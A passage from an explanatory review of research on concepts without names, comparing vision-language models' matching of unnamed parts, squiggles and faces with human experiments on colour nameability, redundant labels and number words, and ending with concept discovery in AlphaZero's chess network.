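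The autoencoder may also lose a concept before selection begins. Peng and colleagues note that its reconstructions contain less information than the original vectors. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's own activations. Those tasks all involved concepts with descriptions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, but the autoencoder could lose information about an unnamed concept in the same way.

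Later methods also select first and describe afterward. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for other variables, but a language model still writes the descriptions. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an autoencoder trained on a separate body of text and treats that training as the step that generates the hypotheses. On this view, the training data and the autoencoder's design limit the hypothesis space, while vocabulary limits only how much of it people can read.

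### Do images and words share a structure?

A system that describes images has to translate between two kinds of representation. If the two had the same structure, a concept in one would have a clear counterpart in the other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested this with analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". In a model's vectors, the analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds if

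$$v_B - v_A + v_C \approx v_D.$$

One study tested text and vision models on 15,455 analogies involving 746 concepts from an existing word list. Each concept's image vector was the average over its downloaded images, about five to ten for most concepts. The correct answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model and below 45% of the time for every vision model. Random guessing would achieve about 1%, so the vision models captured part of the structure.

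Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map between text and image representations preserves all the concepts. Their analogies support this more strongly in one direction than in the other. Suppose the text vectors for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the image vectors are (1,0), (2,5), (3,0) and (4,1), where the second number records lighting. The analogy holds in text, since 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, but fails in images because of the lighting. A linear map from images to text still exists, since it only has to drop the second number, but there is no linear map from text to images because the text has no information about lighting. Analogies that hold in text but fail in images therefore don't rule out an exact translation from images into text, the direction used in captioning.

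All 746 concepts have names, and some, such as countries, are hard to photograph. This gives the text models an advantage. A fairer comparison would also start with relations among images and check whether they hold in text.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, January 2026) reports more favourable results for Gemma 3, a model that processes images and text together. For each concept, the researchers took the model's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a concept vector. They then adjusted a plain grey image until its activations at that layer pointed in a similar direction to the concept vector. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what it showed.

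With vectors from the first layer and a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised over 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. Without hints, it reliably recognised only the animals. A failed image may only mean that the search for it went wrong, so Wybitul and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound.

These results are compatible with the analogy study. Gemma's vectors for the word "Jupiter" and for pictures of Jupiter can point in similar directions even if the relations among hundreds of concepts differ between separately trained models. Gideoni and colleagues also accept that partial alignment is likely.

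Wybitul and colleagues tested only concepts that have names, since every vector began as a word or short phrase. As they mention, their method could start from a sparse autoencoder feature instead, but the last step would be difficult because GPT-5 has to identify the image in one word. A better test for an unnamed concept would be to ask people who know the concept whether the image shows it.

### Finding the step that failed

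Weak encoders, missing vocabulary words and omissions in captions can all produce the same unhelpful list of hypotheses. An experiment can tell these causes apart only by changing one while holding the others fixed.

Gideoni and colleagues connected a vision encoder to a language model and trained the combination on image and text pairs from which they had removed a few concepts, such as "pizza" and "umbrella". The vision encoder could already recognise these objects, and the language model had already learned the words. Detection of the missing concepts still fell from 87.3% to 21.5% in a model with seven billion parameters, and from 84% to 1.2% in a much smaller one.

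The larger model described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. This counted as a failure because the test required the word "pizza". Some of the drop therefore reflects cases where the model lost the name but could still describe the object. But it clearly got the object wrong when it called an umbrella a kite.

For a concept like the labeller's, one can first fit a concept vector to her examples and check it on new ones. Someone then describes the concept as well as possible, and other people try to sort the new examples using that description.

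| Likely cause | Concept vector sorts new examples | People can sort them from the description | The system's score sorts them from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak image encoder | no | yes | no |
| Weak matching of text to images | yes | yes | no |
| Omission by the captioner or proposer | yes | yes | yes |
| Missing words | yes | no | no |

In the toy version of the factory, people can sort every object using the description "furred, and either egg-shaped or blue". If the encoder can also sort them using that description, a failure to find the concept comes from the captioner or proposer. When features vary by degree, people may be unable to sort the objects using any description, even though the labeller still sorts them consistently. This suggests that the words for the concept are missing.

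VisDiff's benchmark, Network Dissection's list, the analogies and the synthesised images can't isolate the effect of missing words, because the correct answer in each is always a word or a phrase. A direct test needs things that people can tell apart reliably but struggle to describe to one another.

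## Experiments comparing things with and without names

People can find the pedal on two different bicycles, and can just as easily find the spot where the handlebars meet the stem, the short bar that holds them to the frame. Only the pedal has an everyday name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) used points like these to test vision-language models, which are language models with an image encoder attached.

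### Matching points across two photographs

The model receives photographs of two objects of the same type, such as two bicycles. The label REF marks one point in the first photograph, and the letters A to D mark four points in the second. The model has to pick the letter that marks the same part as REF. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The photographs come from SPair-71k, a collection of 70,958 image pairs covering 18 types of object, including aeroplanes, bottles and sheep. Every object of a given type has the same set of marked points. The researchers sorted these points by hand into those with and without well-known names, then classed each question as named or unnamed according to its reference point. This gave 11,362 named and 11,792 unnamed samples.

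They scored each model in three ways. For the direct answer, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (" so that it had to produce a letter immediately. For the step-by-step answer, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and a second language model identified the letter chosen in that text. The third measure was a probe of the model's internal representations, which didn't use its written answer. The probe checked whether the activations for a small square around the correct option's point were more similar to those around REF than any other option's were. The researchers ran the probe at every layer of the language model and reported the result from the best layer.

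Qwen3VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, got these scores:

| Reference point | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Probe | Probe minus better verbal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 points |
| Unnamed | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 points |

The step-by-step score is 17.4 points lower for unnamed points, but missing names may not explain all of this. The probe's score is lower too, by 7 points, so the unnamed points are also harder to tell apart in the model's activations. The difference between the two gaps in the last column, 10.4 points, is a rough estimate of how much the lack of a name hurts the model's answers.

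The gap was also wider for unnamed points in most of the other models. The exceptions were InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, two small models whose direct answers were barely better than guessing even on named points. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that these models lack the basic ability the task requires, in which case naming the points would not help much.

Writing out the reasoning helped more when the point had a name. It raised the score of the smaller Qwen3VL-2B by 20.8 on named points and by 9.8 on unnamed ones. In one example, the model identified the reference point as an aeroplane's nose cone and then found the nose cone among the options. In another, the reference point was at the top of a car's rear window. The model labelled two of the options "top of the rear window" and chose the one that was actually at the bottom.

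The researchers present the car as a case where the model lacked a concrete label. But "bottom of the rear window" is ordinary English, and the model applied the wrong description. A few words can also describe the place where the handlebars meet the stem. These results are therefore better evidence about missing names than about concepts that lack even a short description.

### Squiggles and strangers

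Shahgir and colleagues also built two artificial versions of the task, which let them control the size and clarity of what the model had to match. One used ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and squiggles that a program drew by running a smooth curve through random points. The individual squiggles have no names, and it would be hard to describe one well enough to tell it apart from three others.

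The other version used faces. The known faces belonged to celebrities whom the model under test could name, and the unknown faces were AI-generated. An image generator made four new pictures of each person with different poses, lighting and surroundings. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the model couldn't find the answer from gender or ethnicity alone.

| What Qwen3VL-8B had to match | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Probe | Probe minus better verbal answer |
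|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 points |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 points |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 points |

Reasoning in words lowered the model's score on squiggles by 19.4 points. A transcript from Qwen3VL-2B suggests how this happens. The model described the reference squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, then wrote that one of the wrong options had the same roof. The two Gemma models, however, scored two or three points higher on squiggles with reasoning than without it.

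The face results for Qwen3VL-8B are much less striking. The better of its verbal scores was 19.5 points higher for celebrities than for unknown faces, but the probe's score was also 18.7 points higher, so almost all of the advantage was already present in the activations. Names may still have had an effect, because the probe reads layers inside the language model. If the model has already retrieved "Jackie Chan" for two different photographs, that may make their activations more alike. The estimate of 10.4 points for the photographs of objects could likewise be too low if names also improved the probe's score.

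The shapes with names in these tests are also the more familiar ones. A model that has a word for stars was probably trained on thousands of pictures of them, while every squiggle is new to it. Some of the 29-point gap could come from a lack of training on such shapes.

The gap may also shrink as models grow. Direct answers on squiggles improved from 29.0% to 48.4% to 57.1% as the Qwen models went from two to four to eight billion parameters. The largest model in the study had 14 billion, so the results are weak evidence of how much trouble the biggest systems would have.

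Concepts group things that look different, so a test of painting style comes closer to testing them than a test of finding the same squiggle again. The model saw one painting and had to choose which of four others had the same style, meaning that the same painter had made both. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. The probe did no better than the verbal answers on known painters, so this test gives no clear evidence that the model represents style well but can't express it.

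### Reading words off the activations

Shahgir and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to test whether the models were using names. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers to show which token would score highest.

For a patch of an image showing a star, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and" in the early layers of Gemma3-12B. It gave "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed" at around layers 31 to 33, "star" at about layer 34, and "five" in later layers, presumably for the number of points. For a patch from one of the squiggles, it gave "legs".

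The researchers then measured how much the words for different shapes overlapped. If A and B are the sets of tokens that the lens gives for two shapes, the Jaccard distance between them is

$$D_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a star gives the tokens "star", "pointed" and "polygon", while a circle gives "circle", "round" and "polygon". They share one token out of five, so the distance is 0.8. If one squiggle gives "legs", "line" and "polygon" and another gives "legs", "line" and "curve", they share two out of four and the distance is 0.5. From layer 4 onwards in both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, the average distance was larger for common shapes and celebrities than for squiggles and unknown faces.

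This fits the idea that the models match named things by their names, but doesn't prove it. The lens always returns some token, so "legs" may mean nothing. The lens can also return the same words for two squiggles whose activations differ in ways that no word captures, as in the earlier example of two image vectors that differ only along a direction that text can't reach. The probe could match squiggles 86.1% of the time in Qwen3VL-8B, so the activations did contain information that distinguished them.

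### Teaching a model arbitrary names

If the models struggle with squiggles because squiggles have no names, naming the squiggles should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma3-4B to name ten squiggles. Different versions of the models learned ordinary nouns such as "brick" and "anchor", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The models were trained on questions about single images, such as "What is this shape called?", and never on matching shapes across two images.

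| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B, direct answer | Gemma3-4B, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names improved the scores, and the models used the names. When asked to reason step by step, the Qwen model that had learned ordinary nouns wrote that REF and choice D were both stacks of bricks, so the answer was D. The names don't have to describe the shapes to help, since nothing about a squiggle makes it a "brick".

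The training also gave the models a lot of practice looking at these particular squiggles. The probe's accuracy went up after training, so the models had become better at representing the shapes as well as naming them. A fairer comparison would train another copy of the model on the same squiggles for just as long, but without names. The different rankings in the two columns are also hard to explain. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the length of the names may matter, because ordinary nouns took one token each and random strings took almost five.

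### Matching without names

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same two models directly on the matching task, without names. They used 1,000 pairs of images containing squiggles of medium complexity, then tested the models on shapes that had not appeared in training.

Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. On four-by-four mazes, which have right angles and look nothing like squiggles, it rose from 34.2% to 99.4%. Accuracy fell as the shapes became more complicated, to 61.4% on the most complex squiggles and 62.8% on ten-by-ten mazes.

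The model's success on the mazes is evidence against the explanation that it had assigned its own label to each training squiggle, since it would have had no labels for the mazes. The logit lens also gave less distinct words for this model than for the one that had learned ordinary nouns, even though this model matched squiggles more accurately (98.7% against 86.0%). Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient but not necessary for better matching. They are sufficient because teaching names improves matching without any practice in comparing images, and not necessary because training on comparison improves matching for shapes that have no names.

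The first half of this conclusion has weaker support than the second, because the name training also gave the models practice with the shapes. The result on mazes is hard to explain unless the model learned to compare shapes directly.

Training on squiggles helped less with photographs, and it helped unnamed points least. Qwen3VL-2B's direct score rose from 36.6% to 52.3% on named points but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on unnamed ones. The gap grew from about 4 to about 14 percentage points, although the training involved no names. Perhaps practice in comparing images also helps the model use names it already has. The unnamed points may also just be harder to see.

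### People and colours that are hard to name

Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, tested whether people learn a category more easily when its features are easy to name. In their first experiment, participants saw circles divided into three colours and sorted each into box A or box B. One colour always indicated the right box, while the other two were less reliable. The researchers didn't tell participants this rule, but told them after each answer whether they were right.

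For half the participants, the colours were easy to name, such as blue and orange. The others saw colours such as a pinkish grey that people variously called "grey", "slightly neutral lavender" and "light dusty rose". Zettersten and Lupyan chose the colours using almost three million answers from an online colour-naming survey. They measured how easy a colour is to name by

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

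where N is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of people who gave the i-th name. This is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same name. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47. The blue in the experiment had a D of 0.67 and the pinkish grey had a D of 0.05.

People sorted the easily named colours correctly 84.0% of the time and the others 67.7% of the time. The effects in six further experiments were in the same direction. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. In experiments 2A and 2B each person did both versions, so d is the average difference within a person divided by the spread of those differences.

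| Experiment | Features | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Colours | 50 | 1.01 | 0.41 to 1.61 |
| 1B | Colours | 50 | 0.62 | 0.04 to 1.20 |
| 2A | Colours | 39 | 0.95 | 0.57 to 1.33 |
| 2B | Colours | 39 | 0.93 | 0.55 to 1.30 |
| 3A | Random polygons | 48 | 1.12 | 0.49 to 1.74 |
| 3B | Random polygons | 120 | 0.93 | 0.55 to 1.31 |
| 4 | Tangram figures | 119 | 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.83 |

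Zettersten and Lupyan's experiment 2B tested whether colours with familiar names are easier to learn with only because they are easier to tell apart. They picked a new set of colours and had a separate group of people judge whether pairs were the same or different. People took 528 milliseconds on average to spot a difference among both the easily named colours and the others, and made almost no mistakes with either. The easily named colours still led to better learning, by 77.6% to 65.5%. This is close to the test that the photographs of bicycles couldn't quite provide, since ease of naming was the only clear difference between the two sets of colours.

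Experiment 4 controlled for appearance differently, using the same tangram figures in both conditions and rotating them. Its effect was the smallest of the seven, about half the size of most of the others. Visual differences may therefore have inflated some of the earlier results, although the confidence intervals overlap and tangrams differ from colours in other respects.

Most people learned the categories even when the colours were hard to name. Across the first two experiments, 34 of the 50 people in that condition got at least three-quarters of the final block right, compared with 48 of the 50 who saw easily named colours.

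Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that short names make hypotheses easier to form, so it is easier to think "it's about redness" than "it's about that pinkish-purplish colour". If so, human learners have something like a milder form of the text-anchored proposer's problem. But names might also help people remember which colour went with which box, and accuracy scores alone can't distinguish better memory from better hypotheses.

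A later study, *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), repeated the comparison with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. The effect size was 1.06 for adults and 0.57 for children in the last block of training. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the categories made from those colours. This result fits the idea that the words themselves help, though children with larger vocabularies may have other advantages.

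### Labels that add no information

The colour experiments compare features that already differ in how easily people can name them. Experimenters can also use a single category and tell only some learners its name. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland did this in a 2007 experiment, which Kaicher (2025) describes and repeats in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*.

Participants imagined that they were exploring another planet and had to learn which aliens to approach and which to avoid. One type had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head, while the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. After each choice, participants heard a sound indicating whether they were right. Some then also saw or heard a made-up name for that type of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". The name was redundant, because participants could already tell the type from the sound.

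In the original version with four groups, 75 American students took part, and those who received names learned faster. Kaicher gives the effect size as a partial eta squared of 0.07, meaning the difference in learning over time accounted for about 7% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. One group saw written names, one heard spoken names, one received no names, and one saw each alien move to show where it lived. The movement carried the same information as a name but didn't speed up learning in the same way, which suggested that words had a special effect.

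Kaicher ran the experiment online with 76 adults, 19 in each group, and found no sign that the groups with names learned faster. People who heard the names scored 8.5 points higher than people who read them, but neither group differed reliably from people who had no names. She called the result a partial replication because average accuracy differed between the groups, but accepted that it undermined the original claim. In *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, a 2026 preprint on the replication, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams say that the key result failed to replicate.

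Kaicher's 2025 analysis treats each person's nine scores, one per block of trials, as if they came from nine different people, which makes both findings less certain. This exaggerates the evidence for average differences between groups, such as the one between spoken and written names. It can also hide group differences in learning speed, because stable differences between good and bad learners count as noise. Still, the average scores show no advantage for written names, since the group given them scored 3.9 points below the group given no names.

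Names might help people learn some categories and hinder them with others. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computational model in which a name leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category. The name speeds up learning if the category matches that expectation and slows it down otherwise. This could explain mixed experimental results, but it also means that a new word may not help people learn an unfamiliar concept.

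### Quantities without number words

Languages can also be compared, because some have words for concepts that others leave unnamed. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found in *Number as a cognitive technology* that the Pirahã, who live in the Amazon, have no words for exact quantities, not even for the number one.

Pirahã speakers could perfectly match a group of objects with an equal number of other objects, even when the group was large, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. This makes sense if number words are a tool for keeping track of quantities. Someone who can see a row of objects can put one object beside each of them without knowing how many there are, but once the row is out of sight, it helps to have a word like "seven" to remember.

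Pirahã and English speakers differ in many ways besides their number words, so comparing them can't by itself show that the words cause the difference in performance. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson therefore gave Americans the same kinds of matching tasks while a verbal task kept them from counting. The Americans then performed much like the Pirahã. They still had the concept of seven but could not use the word for it during the task.

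Researchers disagree about whether people need number words to represent exact quantities. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some people can count much higher than others. MIT's *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* reports that most of those tested could match quantities accurately only up to the highest number they could count to. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, suggests that people may need a word for an exact quantity above four to represent it. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, a review of three studies of the Pirahã, similarly concludes that language plays a fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three. Frank and colleagues instead concluded that number words don't change people's underlying sense of number but help them keep track of quantities over time and across places.

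The weaker view is that a concept without a word can still guide what people do, as long as the things it applies to are in front of them. The labeller at the factory fits this view. A stronger view is that some concepts may not exist in a person's mind until they learn the word.

### Comparing the models with the people

Both models and people tend to do better with things they can name. The evidence is cleaner for people, because Zettersten and Lupyan matched the easy-to-name and hard-to-name colours for how easily participants could tell them apart. In the experiments on models, the named things were usually also easier to tell apart in the activations. But researchers can examine a model's activations and find that it represents a squiggle well enough to match it even when its answers are wrong, which a person's accuracy scores can't show directly.

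A missing name seems to make some tasks harder, but not impossible, for both people and models. Most participants learned to sort colours they found hard to name, and a model with practice in comparing squiggles could match mazes.

Using words during a task had opposite effects in two of these experiments. Preventing Americans from counting made them worse at matching quantities, while letting Qwen3VL-8B reason in words made it worse at matching squiggles. This may be because the Americans had words for the exact quantities, while the model had only rough phrases like "roof-like" for the squiggles. Such descriptions can hurt performance if the model relies on them more than on the image.

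New names also had a much larger effect on the models than on the people who learned about aliens, but the two experiments used names differently. Once a model had learned which squiggle was the "brick", it could solve the matching task by looking for another brick. The aliens' names appeared only after people had answered, and added no information beyond what people had already got from the sound. A fairer comparison would be to teach people names for squiggles and then give them the models' matching task.

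### From matching to listing

These experiments test matching and learning, not whether a system would put an unnamed concept on a list of candidates. In the matching tasks, the model is always given the right answer as one of four options. In the colour experiments, people have to work out any rule for themselves, but the researchers score how they sort the circles. The first experiment uses only six different circles in each condition, so someone could even learn the right box for each circle without forming a rule.

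A proposer like VisDiff has a harder job, because it has to put the concept into words before anyone can check it. Being good at matching doesn't guarantee success at this. A model could learn to group a new red furred egg with the objects that the labeller keeps, and still offer her only "blue", "egg-shaped" and "furred". Nor does poor matching rule out success, since a model that confuses two points on a car might still produce the right description if it saw a hundred examples of each.

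A small test at the end of Shahgir and colleagues' study comes closest to a listing task. They showed Qwen3VL-2B two synthetic scenes and asked it to describe the differences in its own words. Another language model marked the answers out of ten. After training on squiggles, Qwen3VL-2B's average mark rose from 4.5 to 5.1, so practice in comparing images seems to improve descriptions a little. But the scenes differed in things like colour and position, which English has plenty of words for.

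A direct test could start by teaching people to sort squiggles by a quality that they can't put into words. A caption-based program would then receive the two sorted groups and list candidate descriptions of the difference, and new people would try to sort fresh squiggles using each description. The researchers would repeat the experiment with a quality that has a name and that the model's activations separate equally well. If the program's descriptions worked for the named quality but not for the unnamed one, the lack of a name would be the most likely reason.

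## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero

The squiggle test would begin with a quality chosen by the researchers. AlphaZero is a harder case because nobody knows beforehand which concepts it uses. The program learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so it can't have picked up its concepts from human players or their vocabulary.

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of how the game will end. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore moves and replies, then chooses a line of play.

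### Searching for named concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already had. They treated a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. "Bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took some functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that calculates scores for things like king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 more.

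They then computed each function's value in positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes to predict it. Each probe was a concept vector fitted to one layer's activations and tested on new positions. The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training.

Many of the probes worked. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a fuller preprint of the study, reports that after ten layers the probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position. The piece values the network learned were also close to those in chess books, though it had no human examples to copy.

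This kind of search can only find concepts that someone has already programmed, just as Network Dissection could only apply labels from its list. It is slightly more flexible because a programmer can write a function for an unnamed concept, but only after working out how to define it.

The researchers found one pattern that wasn't on their list by studying the probes' mistakes. They looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search plays out the exchange anyway, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to look ahead a little. The researchers found this pattern without a label for it in advance, but they still had to recognise what the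 12 positions had in common.

McGrath and colleagues also tried breaking the activations down into recurring factors without labels. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. For most named concepts, the probes improved quickly in the early layers, then levelled off or got worse. The researchers concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers, and that understanding the later ones would take new methods of discovery.

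### Why named concepts fade

A similar pattern appears in a chess model with a different design, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), probed four of its 18 layers for six named concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight). Accuracy reached 80 to 85% in the early layers but was typically 50 to 65% by layer 15, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers say the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

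A less dramatic explanation is that the model no longer needs these concepts by its last layers, which have to produce a move rather than describe the board. McGrath and colleagues saw the same decline in AlphaZero for threats and for differences in material. They suggested that the network either used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a more complex form that a linear probe can't read.

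Lomasov and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole position, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But this probe scored only 57 to 67% on standard chess, compared with 77 to 86% for the best linear method, so its drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the information is gone from the deep layers.

Depth is also different from capability. All 18 layers belong to one trained model and contribute to every move, so comparing layer 15 with layer 2 doesn't compare a stronger player with a weaker one. Comparing AlphaZero at different stages of training does, and this comparison gives some support to the idea of growing divergence. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's score for threats became easier to decode as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. Even so, a strong player could disagree with Stockfish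 about how serious a threat is while having the same concept of a threat.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The best linear method scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower on these than on standard positions. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained on standard positions, so they may also have relied on memorised patterns. Training them on Chess960 positions instead gave mixed results, with only 40 examples per concept.

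The fading of named concepts in the late layers doesn't show that unnamed ones have replaced them, but those layers are still a sensible place to look for concepts missing from the lists.

### Choosing where to look

Schut and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on the earlier AlphaZero study, developed a method that doesn't start from a list. They described it in a 2023 preprint and published it as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

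To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

| | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
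| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into separate branches for the move and the expected result, and layer 23 is in the move branch. AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than the human games at both layers. The difference at layer 19 is 412, so AlphaZero's games must vary in at least 412 directions in which the human games do not. Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and chose these two layers for their search.

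They argue that the difference doesn't come from a greater variety of positions, because AlphaZero's games have the slightly lower rank at the input. But a lower rank at the input doesn't rule this out. Suppose one set of objects contains a blue cube and a red egg, and a second set contains the same two objects and a blue egg. Described by the two features "blue" and "egg-shaped", both sets have rank 2. If we add a unit that is active only for objects with both features, the first set still has rank 2, but the second has rank 3. The extra direction comes entirely from a new combination of familiar features, which nobody would call a new concept. AlphaZero's games could likewise raise the rank at layer 19 by reaching unusual combinations of pieces.

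Next, Schut and colleagues needed positions that might involve advanced concepts. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a range of standard openings, and compared the final network with an earlier version rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. They kept the 3,974 positions in which the two networks' policies preferred different moves. In their preprint they put the stronger version's expected score against the weaker one at 0.68 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The standard Elo formula gives a smaller advantage:

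$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-75/400}} \approx 0.61$$

This step favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late. If early in training it had learned something unknown to people, both versions would use it and might agree on the positions that show it best. Some disagreements may also be arbitrary. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to one reply in a well-known opening, and the other two gave over 85% to a different one. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

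### Turning a preference into a vector

In each chosen position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues used an inferior line only if the search rated it clearly lower than the preferred line or explored it clearly less. They assumed that some concept leads AlphaZero to choose the preferred line, and looked for a vector that scores positions along that line higher than positions along the inferior ones.

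Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same step of an inferior line. The concept vector v is the solution to

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \leq T,$$

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the entries to zero, so the vector uses few units. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The full version adds further inferior lines that branch off later. Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition. A working calculation has to rule this out, for example by requiring the preferred line to win by a margin.

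The same calculation works on the factory's objects if we treat the ones the labeller keeps as the preferred lines and the ones she discards as the inferior lines, with a margin of 1. She keeps a red furred egg and discards a red furred cube, so "egg-shaped" needs a weight of at least 1. She keeps a blue furred cube and discards the red one, so "blue" also needs at least 1. Both of the objects she keeps must score at least 1 higher than a blue smooth egg, which she discards, so the weight for "furred" must be at least 1 higher than each of the others. The smallest solution is 1 for blue, 1 for egg-shaped and 2 for furred. These aren't quite her proportions, but they sort all eight kinds of object as she does, and the calculation didn't require anyone to describe her concept.

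The result depends on having enough comparisons. With only the two original heaps, the weights have to add up to at least 1, and "furred" alone satisfies this with exactly the same total weight as her own weighting. A single chess position constrains the vector far less, because even a line ten steps long, with several inferior branches, gives only a few dozen conditions, while a vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries. As long as the differences between the lines are linearly independent, some vector will satisfy all the conditions, whatever AlphaZero's reason for choosing the line. The vector is evidence of a concept only if it also works in other positions.

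The method can also miss concepts that the network has. It assumes that concepts are linear and that each one uses few units. It also looks for one concept behind each plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. If AlphaZero chose a line for two reasons, the vector could mix them or capture only one.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At layer 19, the vectors correctly ordered 99% of new comparisons for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. About ten examples were often enough to find the vector for a piece.

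To test whether the network used the strategic concepts, they then shifted its activations slightly towards each theme's concept vector and let it choose a move. It solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the more accurate vectors helped most. McGrath and colleagues' probes could not show that a network uses a concept, since it may contain information that it never uses. But the test covered named themes, so it supports the method in general more than any particular new concept.

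### Can another network learn it?

Many of the vectors found this way represent familiar concepts or fit only one position. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues first collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the concept vector than an inferior line at every step.

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks seem ready to attack the black king. Most players would attack by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves the queen back to the first rank, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but say it is hard to label without oversimplifying.

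They then tested whether a student could learn the concept from its prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. They chose the latest version whose preferred move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

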